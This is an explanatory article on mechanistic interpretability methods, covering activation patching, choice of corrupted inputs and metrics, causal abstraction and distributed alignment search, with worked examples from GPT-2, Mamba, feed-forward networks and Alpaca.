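# Causal Intervention Methods for Interpreting Neural Networks of Any Architecture

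## What is activation patching, and why might it work on any neural network?

Activation patching is a technique for finding out how a neural network arrives at its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, copies them into a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. If the output moves towards the one the network gave for the original input, the copied numbers carry information that the output depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out from a network's internal computations what algorithm it has learned.

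Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for the method: interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. They advise against "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for a variant that adds random noise to the input. The statistical idea, mediation analysis, predates its use on neural networks. It measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may help a patient directly and also indirectly, by changing whether the patient takes aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this idea to language models, with the prompt as the treatment, the model's choice of next word as the outcome, and individual neurons as the intermediate variables. The study measured gender bias by comparing the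 probabilities of two candidate continuations of prompts such as "The nurse said that".

Most of what researchers know about activation patching comes from studying transformers, the networks that underlie most large language models. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, open by asking how well current interpretability techniques will generalise to future models. Activation patching is a natural candidate to generalise, since its definition refers only to a network's internal numbers.

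### Activations, computational graphs and sites

A trained network's weights stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers, or vectors of numbers, that it computes while processing an input, and they vary with the input. Activation patching changes activations and leaves the weights fixed.

To specify which activation to change, a researcher needs to describe the network as a computational graph. The nodes are intermediate values, and an edge runs from one node to another when the network uses the first value to compute the second. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat such a graph as a causal model. If a researcher sets one node to a new value and recomputes everything downstream, any change in the output is an effect of that node.

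A site is the place in the graph where the researcher intervenes. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each token at each stage of processing. A site in a language model therefore usually combines a stage with a token position, such as "the output of layer 5 at the word *mango*". The researcher chooses how finely to divide the graph, so one node may stand for a whole layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the network's behaviour on a particular task.

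### The anatomy of a transformer and of Mamba

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP. The attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Researchers can read these weights to see which earlier tokens a head drew on. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, another matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token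 in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Mamba, which *Mamba* (2023) introduced, is a state space model: a recurrent network that carries earlier tokens forward in a state of fixed size. It too has a residual stream to which each layer adds. Inside the layer, however, there are no attention heads and no separate MLP. A Mamba layer projects the vector at each position into two branches. On the main branch, a short convolution mixes each position with the three before it, a nonlinear function follows, and the result, xₜ for the token at position t, enters the recurrent part:

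hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + D xₜ

Here h is the state and y is the recurrence's output. The entries of Aₜ lie between 0 and 1, so at each token the layer keeps some fraction of its old state and adds something from the new input. Mamba computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the current token, so the layer can retain information from some tokens and forget others, which is why the model is called "selective". The other branch skips these steps and acts as a gate. The layer multiplies y by it, element by element, then projects the product back to the residual stream. Information passes between tokens only through the convolution and the state.

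The computation this design needs to read a text grows linearly with the text's length, and the design has no direct counterpart to the table of weights that researchers can inspect in an attention head.

### One experiment from start to finish

The standard small task for explaining patching is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defined it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, which is a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A sentence introduces two people, one of them then gives something away, and the model must name the other. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". Kristi, the subject, appears twice, and Juana is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a short algorithm solves it: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice,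 and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The mean difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still includes the task.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a network represents which name has appeared twice. For simplicity, let each name be a single token.

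In the clean run, the network processes "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", and the researcher saves the activations and records the probability of "Juana". In the corrupted run, the network processes the same prompt with one word changed: "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana gave it to". The right answer is now "Kristi", and the probability of "Juana" is low. In the patched run, the network processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one chosen site with the value saved from the clean run. The site might be the residual stream after a middle layer, at the position of the repeated name. The rest of the computation uses the new value, and the researcher records the probability of "Juana" again.

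Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, give the usual formula for the result, the normalised indirect effect:

indirect effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For example, if the probability of "Juana" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.65 in the patched run, the indirect effect is (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Copying one vector has recovered 80% of the probability lost by changing the name. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. The effect can also fall outside this range, and a negative value means that the patch pushed the network further from the clean answer. Some researchers leave out the denominator. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts, reports the plain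 difference between the patched and corrupted probabilities, and the activation it copies in is a mean over many clean runs.

A single result from one site is not very informative, so researchers repeat the patched run for every site of interest and average over many prompts. The example prompt has eleven tokens, counting the full stop, so patching the residual stream at every token after each layer of a 12-layer model takes 132 runs per pair of prompts.

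Two corners of such a sweep always come out at 1, so they are uninformative. The prompts differ only at the repeated name, so restoring the input vector at that position turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. The network computes its prediction from the vector at the last position after the last layer, so restoring that vector restores the clean output. Researchers look between these corners for the layers where the effect fades at the repeated name and grows at the final word. Somewhere in those layers, the network has moved the information from one position to the other. Researchers can then look for the component that moved it with a finer sweep over attention heads, or over the convolution and state in Mamba.

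### Restoring and corrupting

The experiment above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. In the reverse experiment, which they call noising, researchers run the clean prompt, overwrite one activation with its corrupted value, and see whether the answer breaks. Denoising tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the site is necessary to keep it. Researchers who treat the two as interchangeable will misread their results.

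Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why restoring and corrupting components can give different results. Components A and B feed C, which feeds the output. Suppose C needs both A and B. Restoring only one of them doesn't help because the other is still corrupted, so a restoring sweep finds only C. A corrupting sweep finds all three, because corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Now suppose C needs only one of A and B. Restoring either is enough, so a restoring sweep finds all three components. A corrupting sweep misses A and B, because C can still use whichever one is intact. Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output only when the researcher has disabled the heads that normally do so.

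Restoring one component can be sufficient to bring back the answer even when other components are needed to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then recognises the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, but the head still matters because the neuron's saved value already contains the result of the head's work in the clean run. Restoring finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which all the relevant information passes, but not everything upstream that produced the information. To separate routes through the graph, researchers use path patching, which applies a patch only along chosen edges.

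### Choosing the corrupted input

The crudest way to replace an activation is to set it to zero. Wang and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary value because later parts of the network may have come to rely on the average activation at a site, and removing that average disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. They found that zeroing gave noisy results and instead used average activations over sentences with the same grammatical form and three unrelated names. This average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the presence of a name at a given position, and removes what varies, such as which name it is.

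Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise, which requires no second prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), an influential study of how a language model recalls facts, added noise to the vectors of the subject's name, with a spread three times that of the model's token vectors. It used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, to which the model gave an average probability of 27.0%. After corruption, restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, at whichever layer worked best, brought the probability to 19.5% on average. The amount of noise matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less of it the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption.

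Noise gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the experiment may measure a malfunction instead of normal behavior. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this by running the same experiments with noise and with swapped words. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times higher than the peak from replacing the subject, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Noise therefore made factual recall look much more concentrated in those layers than word swaps did.

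Their evidence from IOI goes further towards an explanation. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the answer, called "name movers", put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object in clean prompts. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name for the other one, these heads attended to the new indirect object as usual. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers then recovered the full clean logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). So the noise had also damaged something other than the information under study, and the patch could not repair it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave sharper peaks than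 noise. They recommend swapping words wherever possible, and Sharma and colleagues followed this advice when applying the method to Mamba.

Swapping activations requires the two prompts to line up token by token, because a patch copies the activation at one position in one run into the same position in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models cope with corrupted text, therefore had to exclude corruptions that change the number of tokens from its patching experiments. For a similar reason, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso restricted their position-by-position patching to the three sentence templates in which the names appear in the same places.

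A swap must also change the answer. If the corrupted prompt gives the same answer with the same confidence, clean minus corrupted in the formula is zero and there is nothing to restore. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, automatically generates corrupted prompts and separates those meant to change the answer from those meant to preserve it, such as paraphrases. Paraphrases are useless for discovery, but they help check afterwards whether a finding is robust.

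Among the swaps that do change something, each one tests a different property. Heimersheim and Nanda set out several for the IOI task. Adapted to the mango sentence, they look like this:

| Corrupted prompt | What has changed | What patching then traces |
|---|---|---|
| Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana gave it to | Which of the two names repeats | The identity and the position of the indirect object |
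| Kristi and Juana found a mango. Juana gave it to | The two names have traded places throughout | The identity of the indirect object, whose position stays the same |
| Marta and Elena found a mango. Elena gave it to | Both names | Where the network represents the names themselves |
| Juana and Kristi found a mango. Marta gave it to | No name repeats | Whether any name repeats at all |

These differences can change which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, their sweep missed most of the three name-mover heads. When they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every version of the experiment found all three. The results differed because the name movers copy the name itself, and only the second corruption replaced the names with new ones.

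### Choosing a metric

The worked example measured the probability of the right answer. Probability is easy to understand, but it can't fall below zero, which can make harmful effects hard to detect. GPT-2 small contains two heads that push its output away from the correct name. Wang and colleagues suggest that they help the model hedge its guesses. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower threshold at −0.027 when probability was the metric. In their corrupted runs, the probability of the correct name averaged 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. One of the two heads, with an effect of −0.022, escaped detection.

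Probabilities also distort the size of a component's effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

For these reasons both papers prefer the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. It has no lower bound, responds to small contributions, and is unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally. The formula for the indirect effect stays the same, with logit differences in place of probabilities. However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this metric can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the network will lower the wrong name's logit and appear to restore the behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and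 a patch damages the computation so badly that both names get the same logit. The difference is then 0, and the indirect effect is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, which suggests that half the behaviour has been restored when none of it has. Looking at the two logits separately exposes the error.

Two other common metrics are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and accuracy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution of next-token probabilities with that of the clean run, so it detects changes in either direction, including many that are irrelevant to the task. Accuracy, the share of prompts the network gets right, doesn't change until a patch moves the answer past a threshold, and the whole change is then attributed to that patch. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy is better suited to the final check of a hypothesis than to the search for one. They advise computing several metrics,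 since each takes almost no compute beyond the run itself, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

### What a positive result licenses

The invented effect of 0.80 supports the claim that the activation at the chosen site holds information that distinguishes "Kristi came up twice" from "Juana came up twice", and that later parts of the network use it.

The contrast between the inputs limits what patching can show. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss the components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because they behave the same way on both prompts. Those components may still be essential to the answer. *When Models Decide and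 When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, states that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The study swaps either the letter that marks the right option or the option's text, to distinguish the components that handle each.

The result also doesn't cover other kinds of sentence. A site that matters on IOI prompts may do something else on computer code, and patching on IOI prompts could not reveal it. Copying a whole vector also doesn't show in what form the vector holds the information. The site might encode the repeated name, its position in the sentence, or only a signal that some name has repeated. A second corruption from the table can narrow this down, and distributed alignment search addresses the question more directly by learning which part of a vector to swap.

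### Why the procedure is general

Activation patching needs a function f that computes the output, an intermediate value v, and two inputs, x and x′. Ferrando and colleagues write the patched output in the notation of causal inference, which with these symbols is f(x | do(v = v(x′))). This is the output on x when the researcher sets v to the value it would have had on x′. The expression contains no attention heads, layers or tokens, which become relevant only when a researcher chooses which v to replace.

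*pyvene* (2024), a library for interventions, supports feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks as well as transformers. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a tool that wraps the modules of a model written in the PyTorch framework, so a researcher can read or overwrite the output of any submodule during a run. When Sharma and colleagues adapted the method to Mamba, they kept the clean, corrupted and patched runs and the formula. Instead of heads and MLPs, they patched the output of the recurrent part, the gate, and the output of the whole block. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same normalised formula, scaled from 0 to 100%, to models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right.

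The definition of activation patching is more general than the evidence for how to do it well. Zhang and Nanda ran all their comparisons on transformers of up to 6 billion parameters and left other architectures to future work. Part of the case for using the logit difference also depends on the transformer's design. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit because the output is a sum of what the components add to the residual stream, so a component can easily raise the logit difference by a fixed amount. This argument should also apply to Mamba, which has a residual stream, but using the logit difference in a network without one would need a new justification. Choosing where to patch also depends on prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues patched attention heads because they already had good reason to think that heads move information between words, and they used the heads'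 attention weights to interpret the results.

Activation patching will run on a network with an unfamiliar design and produce a number for every site tested. It is much less clear that the method is dependable on an architecture nobody has studied, where researchers have to choose the sites, contrasts and metric without prior experience to guide them.

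## What do causal abstraction and distributed alignment search add?

Patching a whole vector shows that a site matters, but not what the site encodes or what computation uses it. Causal abstraction uses patching to test a specific hypothesis about both. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following and works out what the algorithm would output if one of its intermediate values changed. The researcher then makes the corresponding change inside the network and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's.

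### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of the others. In a network, the variables are the activations, and the mechanisms come from the weights and the nonlinear functions. In an algorithm, the variables are the inputs, the intermediate results and the answer, and the mechanisms are the steps.

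An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. The simplest fixes a variable at a constant, regardless of the values of the other variables, and leaves the remaining mechanisms unchanged. An interchange intervention takes that constant from another run, as in activation patching. The source is the input whose run supplies the value, and the base is the input whose run receives it. Researchers can apply the same operation to an algorithm and calculate the result.

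Like the definition of patching, these definitions don't depend on the architecture, and they don't assume a graph either. One variable counts as a cause of another if changing it, with everything else held fixed, can change the other, so the mechanisms determine the graph. The definitions cover transformers, Mamba models and even sorting routines. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues apply the framework to bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items. They write it as a model with infinitely many variables, then simplify it into one whose variables depend on each other in cycles. Interchange interventions apply to fewer models, since they need inputs, outputs and no cycles. A recurrent network reading a text of fixed length meets this condition, because its state at each step is a separate variable.

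### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Comparing the two models requires an alignment, which sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover group of unused variables. For each variable of the algorithm, the alignment also includes a function that translates the matching group's activations into a value of that variable. For example, the function might translate four numbers into "true" or "false".

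The researcher has to specify the groups and how to translate inputs and outputs. Running both models on the same inputs then determines how to translate the intermediate variables. If an input produces certain activations in a group, and the algorithm computes "true" for the matching variable, those activations translate to "true". If two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm computes different values for the matching variable, no consistent translation exists and the alignment is wrong.

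The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening and translating give the same result in either order. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

τ(L with I ← i, run on x) = H with τ(I ← i), run on τ(x)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, x is an input, τ is the translation, and I ← i is an intervention that sets the variables I to the values i. On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network and translates the outcome. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention, then runs the algorithm with both. The two sides must match for every input and every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

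The definition is older than its use on neural networks. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) compared several notions of abstraction between causal models of any kind. Beckers and Halpern judged constructive abstraction the cleanest, though they expected weaker notions to suit some applications. Part of their motivation was explainable AI, where a causal model is often available but too complicated for people to understand. They also examined a looser relation, exact transformation, which doesn't require each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level ones. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) set it aside because examples suggested that it was too flexible. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then applied constructive abstraction to neural networks. It showed that the relation holds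 when interchange interventions on matching variables have matching effects, so researchers can test for it.

### The hierarchical equality task

The standard worked example is a task from developmental and cognitive psychology, where researchers use it to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the question is whether the first pair stands in the same relation as the second:

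(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

left = (x₁ = x₂)

right = (x₃ = x₄)

answer = (left = right)

In the base input (A, A, B, B), both pairs are equal, so the variables "left" and "right" are both true. They match, so the algorithm outputs true. In the source input (A, C, D, E), both pairs are unequal, so left and right are both false, and the output is again true. If we replace the base's value of left with the source's, left becomes false and right stays true. They differ, so the algorithm outputs false.

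Neither input gives false on its own, which makes this a demanding test. The network would still answer true if the patch had no effect, or if it carried over everything the network had computed about the source. To get false for the right reason, the patch has to transfer the left relation and leave the right one unchanged.

The same experiment can reject a rival algorithm. Suppose the network stores only the first object, x₁, and does all the comparing in its last step. This algorithm also answers every input correctly, so ordinary behaviour can't distinguish the two. Interventions can, as the predictions for the base (A, A, B, B) show:

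| Source input | The source's own answer | Prediction if "left" moves | Prediction if x₁ moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, C, D, E) | true | false | true |
| (C, C, D, E) | false | true | false |

In the second row, moving x₁ turns the base into (C, A, B, B), which has an unequal left pair and an equal right pair.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand to satisfy the definition exactly. Four of the eight neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to "left", the other four correspond to "right", and the alignment ignores the later hidden neurons. With three possible objects there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources, one for each variable. They checked in code that the network and the algorithm agree across all these interventions. They describe getting from the network to the algorithm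 by dropping the ignored neurons, merging each group of four into one variable, and reducing that variable's continuous values to true or false.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how closely they match with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is simply how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat IIA as one case of approximate abstraction, in which a researcher chooses how to measure similarity, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the results. The logit difference from ordinary patching also fits this scheme.

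An IIA of 0.5 can mean that patching the site has no effect on the output. In the equality task, if the examples are balanced, a random source has the same value of "left" as the base about half the time. In those cases the algorithm predicts no change and the patch produces none, so the two agree. In the other half the algorithm predicts a flip, and the patch doesn't produce one. The baseline is higher on tasks where swaps rarely change the answer, so a score of 0.7 may be impressive on one task and nearly worthless on another.

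### Variables spread over several neurons

So far each variable has had its own neurons. Training does not favor this arrangement, because a later layer can read a combination of neurons as easily as a single one. Individual neurons often help represent several concepts, and one concept may involve many neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". With inputs coded as 0 and 1, the hidden values are

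h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1, so its answers are always correct. The obvious alignment matches h₁ with p and h₂ with q. We can test this with the base input p = 0, q = 1, where the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input p = 1, q = 1, where they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the alignment is right, replacing the base value of h₁ with the source value should change p to 1 and make the answer true. But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers false.

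The network represents p and q separately, but a researcher might conclude otherwise because it does so along axes tilted by 20 degrees from the neurons' own. Rotating the hidden vector by 20 degrees in the opposite direction makes the first coordinate exactly p and the second exactly q. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and rotating back then gives the right answer on every input.

### How distributed alignment search works

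Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent. A case with two neurons shows what the swap does. Let the base activations be (3, 1) and the source activations (1, 5), and suppose the variable of interest lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

z₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The base becomes (4/√2, −2/√2) and the source becomes (6/√2, 4/√2). The swap takes z₁ from the source and keeps z₂ from the base, which gives (6/√2, −2/√2). Rotating back gives (4, 2). The two neurons now add up to 6, as in the source, and the first still exceeds the second by 2, as in the base. No swap of whole neurons produces this vector. Replacing the first neuron gives (1, 1), replacing the second gives (3, 5), and replacing both gives (1, 5).

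For a vector of d activations, DAS uses a d × d orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix turns a vector (and may reflect it) without changing its length, and the transpose of the matrix, Rᵀ, undoes the operation. Before training, the researcher chooses a site, a variable of the algorithm and a number of dimensions k to assign to that variable. Each training step then goes as follows:

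1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the activations h_b and h_s at the site.
2. Rotate both vectors, to get R h_b and R h_s.
3. Replace the first k entries of R h_b with those of R h_s.
4. Multiply the mixed vector by Rᵀ, put the result back at the site in the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Calculate what the algorithm outputs on the base input when its variable takes the value from the source.
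6. Compare the two outputs, and adjust R to bring them closer.

The loss in the last step is the cross-entropy. When the algorithm predicts a single answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer. Its sum over many pairs of inputs measures how badly the swaps under the current R reproduce the algorithm's predictions. Gradient descent changes only R, not the network or the algorithm.

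To align two variables at once, the researcher assigns each one its own block of rotated coordinates and takes each block's values from a different source input. The remaining coordinates keep their values from the base input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explicitly reserves these remaining coordinates for activity irrelevant to the algorithm. It also describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

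DAS still involves a separate search for k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to single time steps of a sequence, trains separately for different values of k and keeps the best. The final score comes from interventions held out of training, which is important because the alignment itself is trained.

### What DAS found on the equality task

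Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons on the hierarchical equality task. The objects were random vectors, and the networks answered perfectly on vectors they had not seen in training. The researchers then used DAS to search each layer for the two relations, "left" and "right".

In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 8 dimensions for each variable, which together fill the 16-dimensional layer, and 0.97 with only 2 for each. A search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached at most 0.60. Converting the learned rotation into the nearest alignment that used whole neurons gave a score of 0.73. Neurons would therefore have been the wrong units for this network. The DAS scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.67 in the second layer and were close to 0.5 in the third, as one would expect if the network combines the two relations soon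 after computing them.

The rival algorithm that stores only the first object scored between 0.49 and 0.52 in the first layer, no better than chance. A third algorithm, with "left" as its only intermediate variable, scored up to 0.99. This is consistent with the two-variable account, because the third algorithm is a less detailed version of the same algorithm. The scores are on training interventions and come from the best of three random starts, so they are somewhat high, but not by enough to explain the gap between DAS and the neuron-based methods.

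Geiger, Wu and colleagues also asked whether the part of the vector for "left" was made up of information about the separate objects. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace to look for x₁, the first object's identity. The second rotation scored 0.50 or 0.51, so they found no sign that x₁ was stored there.

The same check had a different outcome on BERT, a transformer language model, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as the variable "the first word entails the second". Inside that subspace, however, a second rotation could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace was therefore closer to a representation of both words, from which later layers could work out the relation, than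 to a representation of the relation itself. The perfect score was accurate, but a reader who saw only that score could wrongly conclude that BERT had already computed the relation at that layer.

### Boundless DAS and larger models

Running DAS once for every possible k is affordable with 16 neurons and hopeless with thousands. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the search with a learned boundary. In their version, Boundless DAS, each rotated coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it comes from the source. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between boundaries b₁ and b₂, the weight of coordinate number j is

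m_j = sigmoid((j − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − j)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight is near 1 between the boundaries and near 0 outside them. Because the weight changes gradually at each boundary, gradient descent can move the boundaries while it trains the rotation. The temperature β shrinks during training, which makes the change more abrupt, and for the final evaluation the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

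They applied the method to Alpaca, a transformer with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price and two amounts, for example $1.30 and $8.55, and told Alpaca to say yes only if the price was between them. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Its activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so each rotation matrix had 16.8 million parameters.

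Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The first has one intermediate variable, which records whether the price exceeds the lower limit. The second has two variables, which record whether the price satisfies each limit. A swap in this second algorithm works much like the one in the equality task. If the base price lies inside its bracket and the source price is below its own lower limit, copying the lower-limit variable from the source to the base should turn yes into no. The third algorithm computes the midpoint of the bracket and measures the price's distance from it. The fourth stores the bracket as a single unit and compares the price with it at the end.

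| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Check against the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Checks against both limits | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket as one unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The random-rotation column is the baseline for the other scores. The two algorithms with limit checks beat a random rotation by 0.36 to 0.40, and the other two by only 0.10 to 0.12. In successful runs each variable needed 5–10% of the space, or very roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions.

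Wu and colleagues also tested whether the alignment holds on prompts unlike those used to train it. They trained a rotation on prompts with the bracket fixed at $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the old bracket and 0.95 on the new. For the algorithm that checks both limits, the alignment still scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Alpaca's own accuracy was 0.84 in both settings. Even on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best IIA was 0.71, which suggests that the model often used the same variables and made its error elsewhere.

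The transfer tests mattered most in a control experiment, where Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a similarly sized network with random weights that could not do the task. At some positions it still scored 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always predicting the most common answer, but it scored zero on every transfer test. In the original DAS work, too, scores on random networks rose once the hidden layers were far larger than the input. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can find directions that steer the output of a network that has learned nothing. A score on the data used to train the alignment is therefore weak evidence, and the Alpaca result is persuasive mainly because the alignment transferred.

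According to Wu and colleagues, if IIA reaches 100%, a researcher can conclude from the theory that the algorithm correctly describes the network's causal structure, though other algorithms may too. A low score is much less conclusive, because the network may encode the variable in a highly nonlinear way, or nobody may have thought of the right algorithm.

### The linear representation hypothesis

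A rotation can isolate a variable only if the variable occupies a linear subspace of the activations, meaning a direction or the span of several directions. DAS therefore relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts in this way. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work by Park and colleagues. Under part of that definition, a direction represents a yes-or-no attribute if adding some of it to the model's internal vector for a text makes the attribute more probable.

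There is a good deal of evidence for the hypothesis in language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of places and times, and by Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across varied topics. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly stored features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so there can be room for many concepts. However, a network with more features than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the usual explanation, that networks use almost perpendicular directions and tolerate some interference between them. Swapping one concept's subspace in DAS may therefore also transfer a little of another concept.

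*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as equivalent. DAS doesn't need the strictest form, in which every concept is a single direction, because a variable may take up as many dimensions as the researcher chooses or the learned boundary allows. But it does need a rotation that separates the variable from everything else at the site.

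It matters whether this holds outside transformers, because the method is meant to work on any network. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it does. In a simplified mathematical model of language, linear structure comes from learning the probabilities of next words given their contexts, and doesn't depend on the architecture. The proof applies only to that model, though, so it doesn't establish that a particular layer of a trained network has linear structure.

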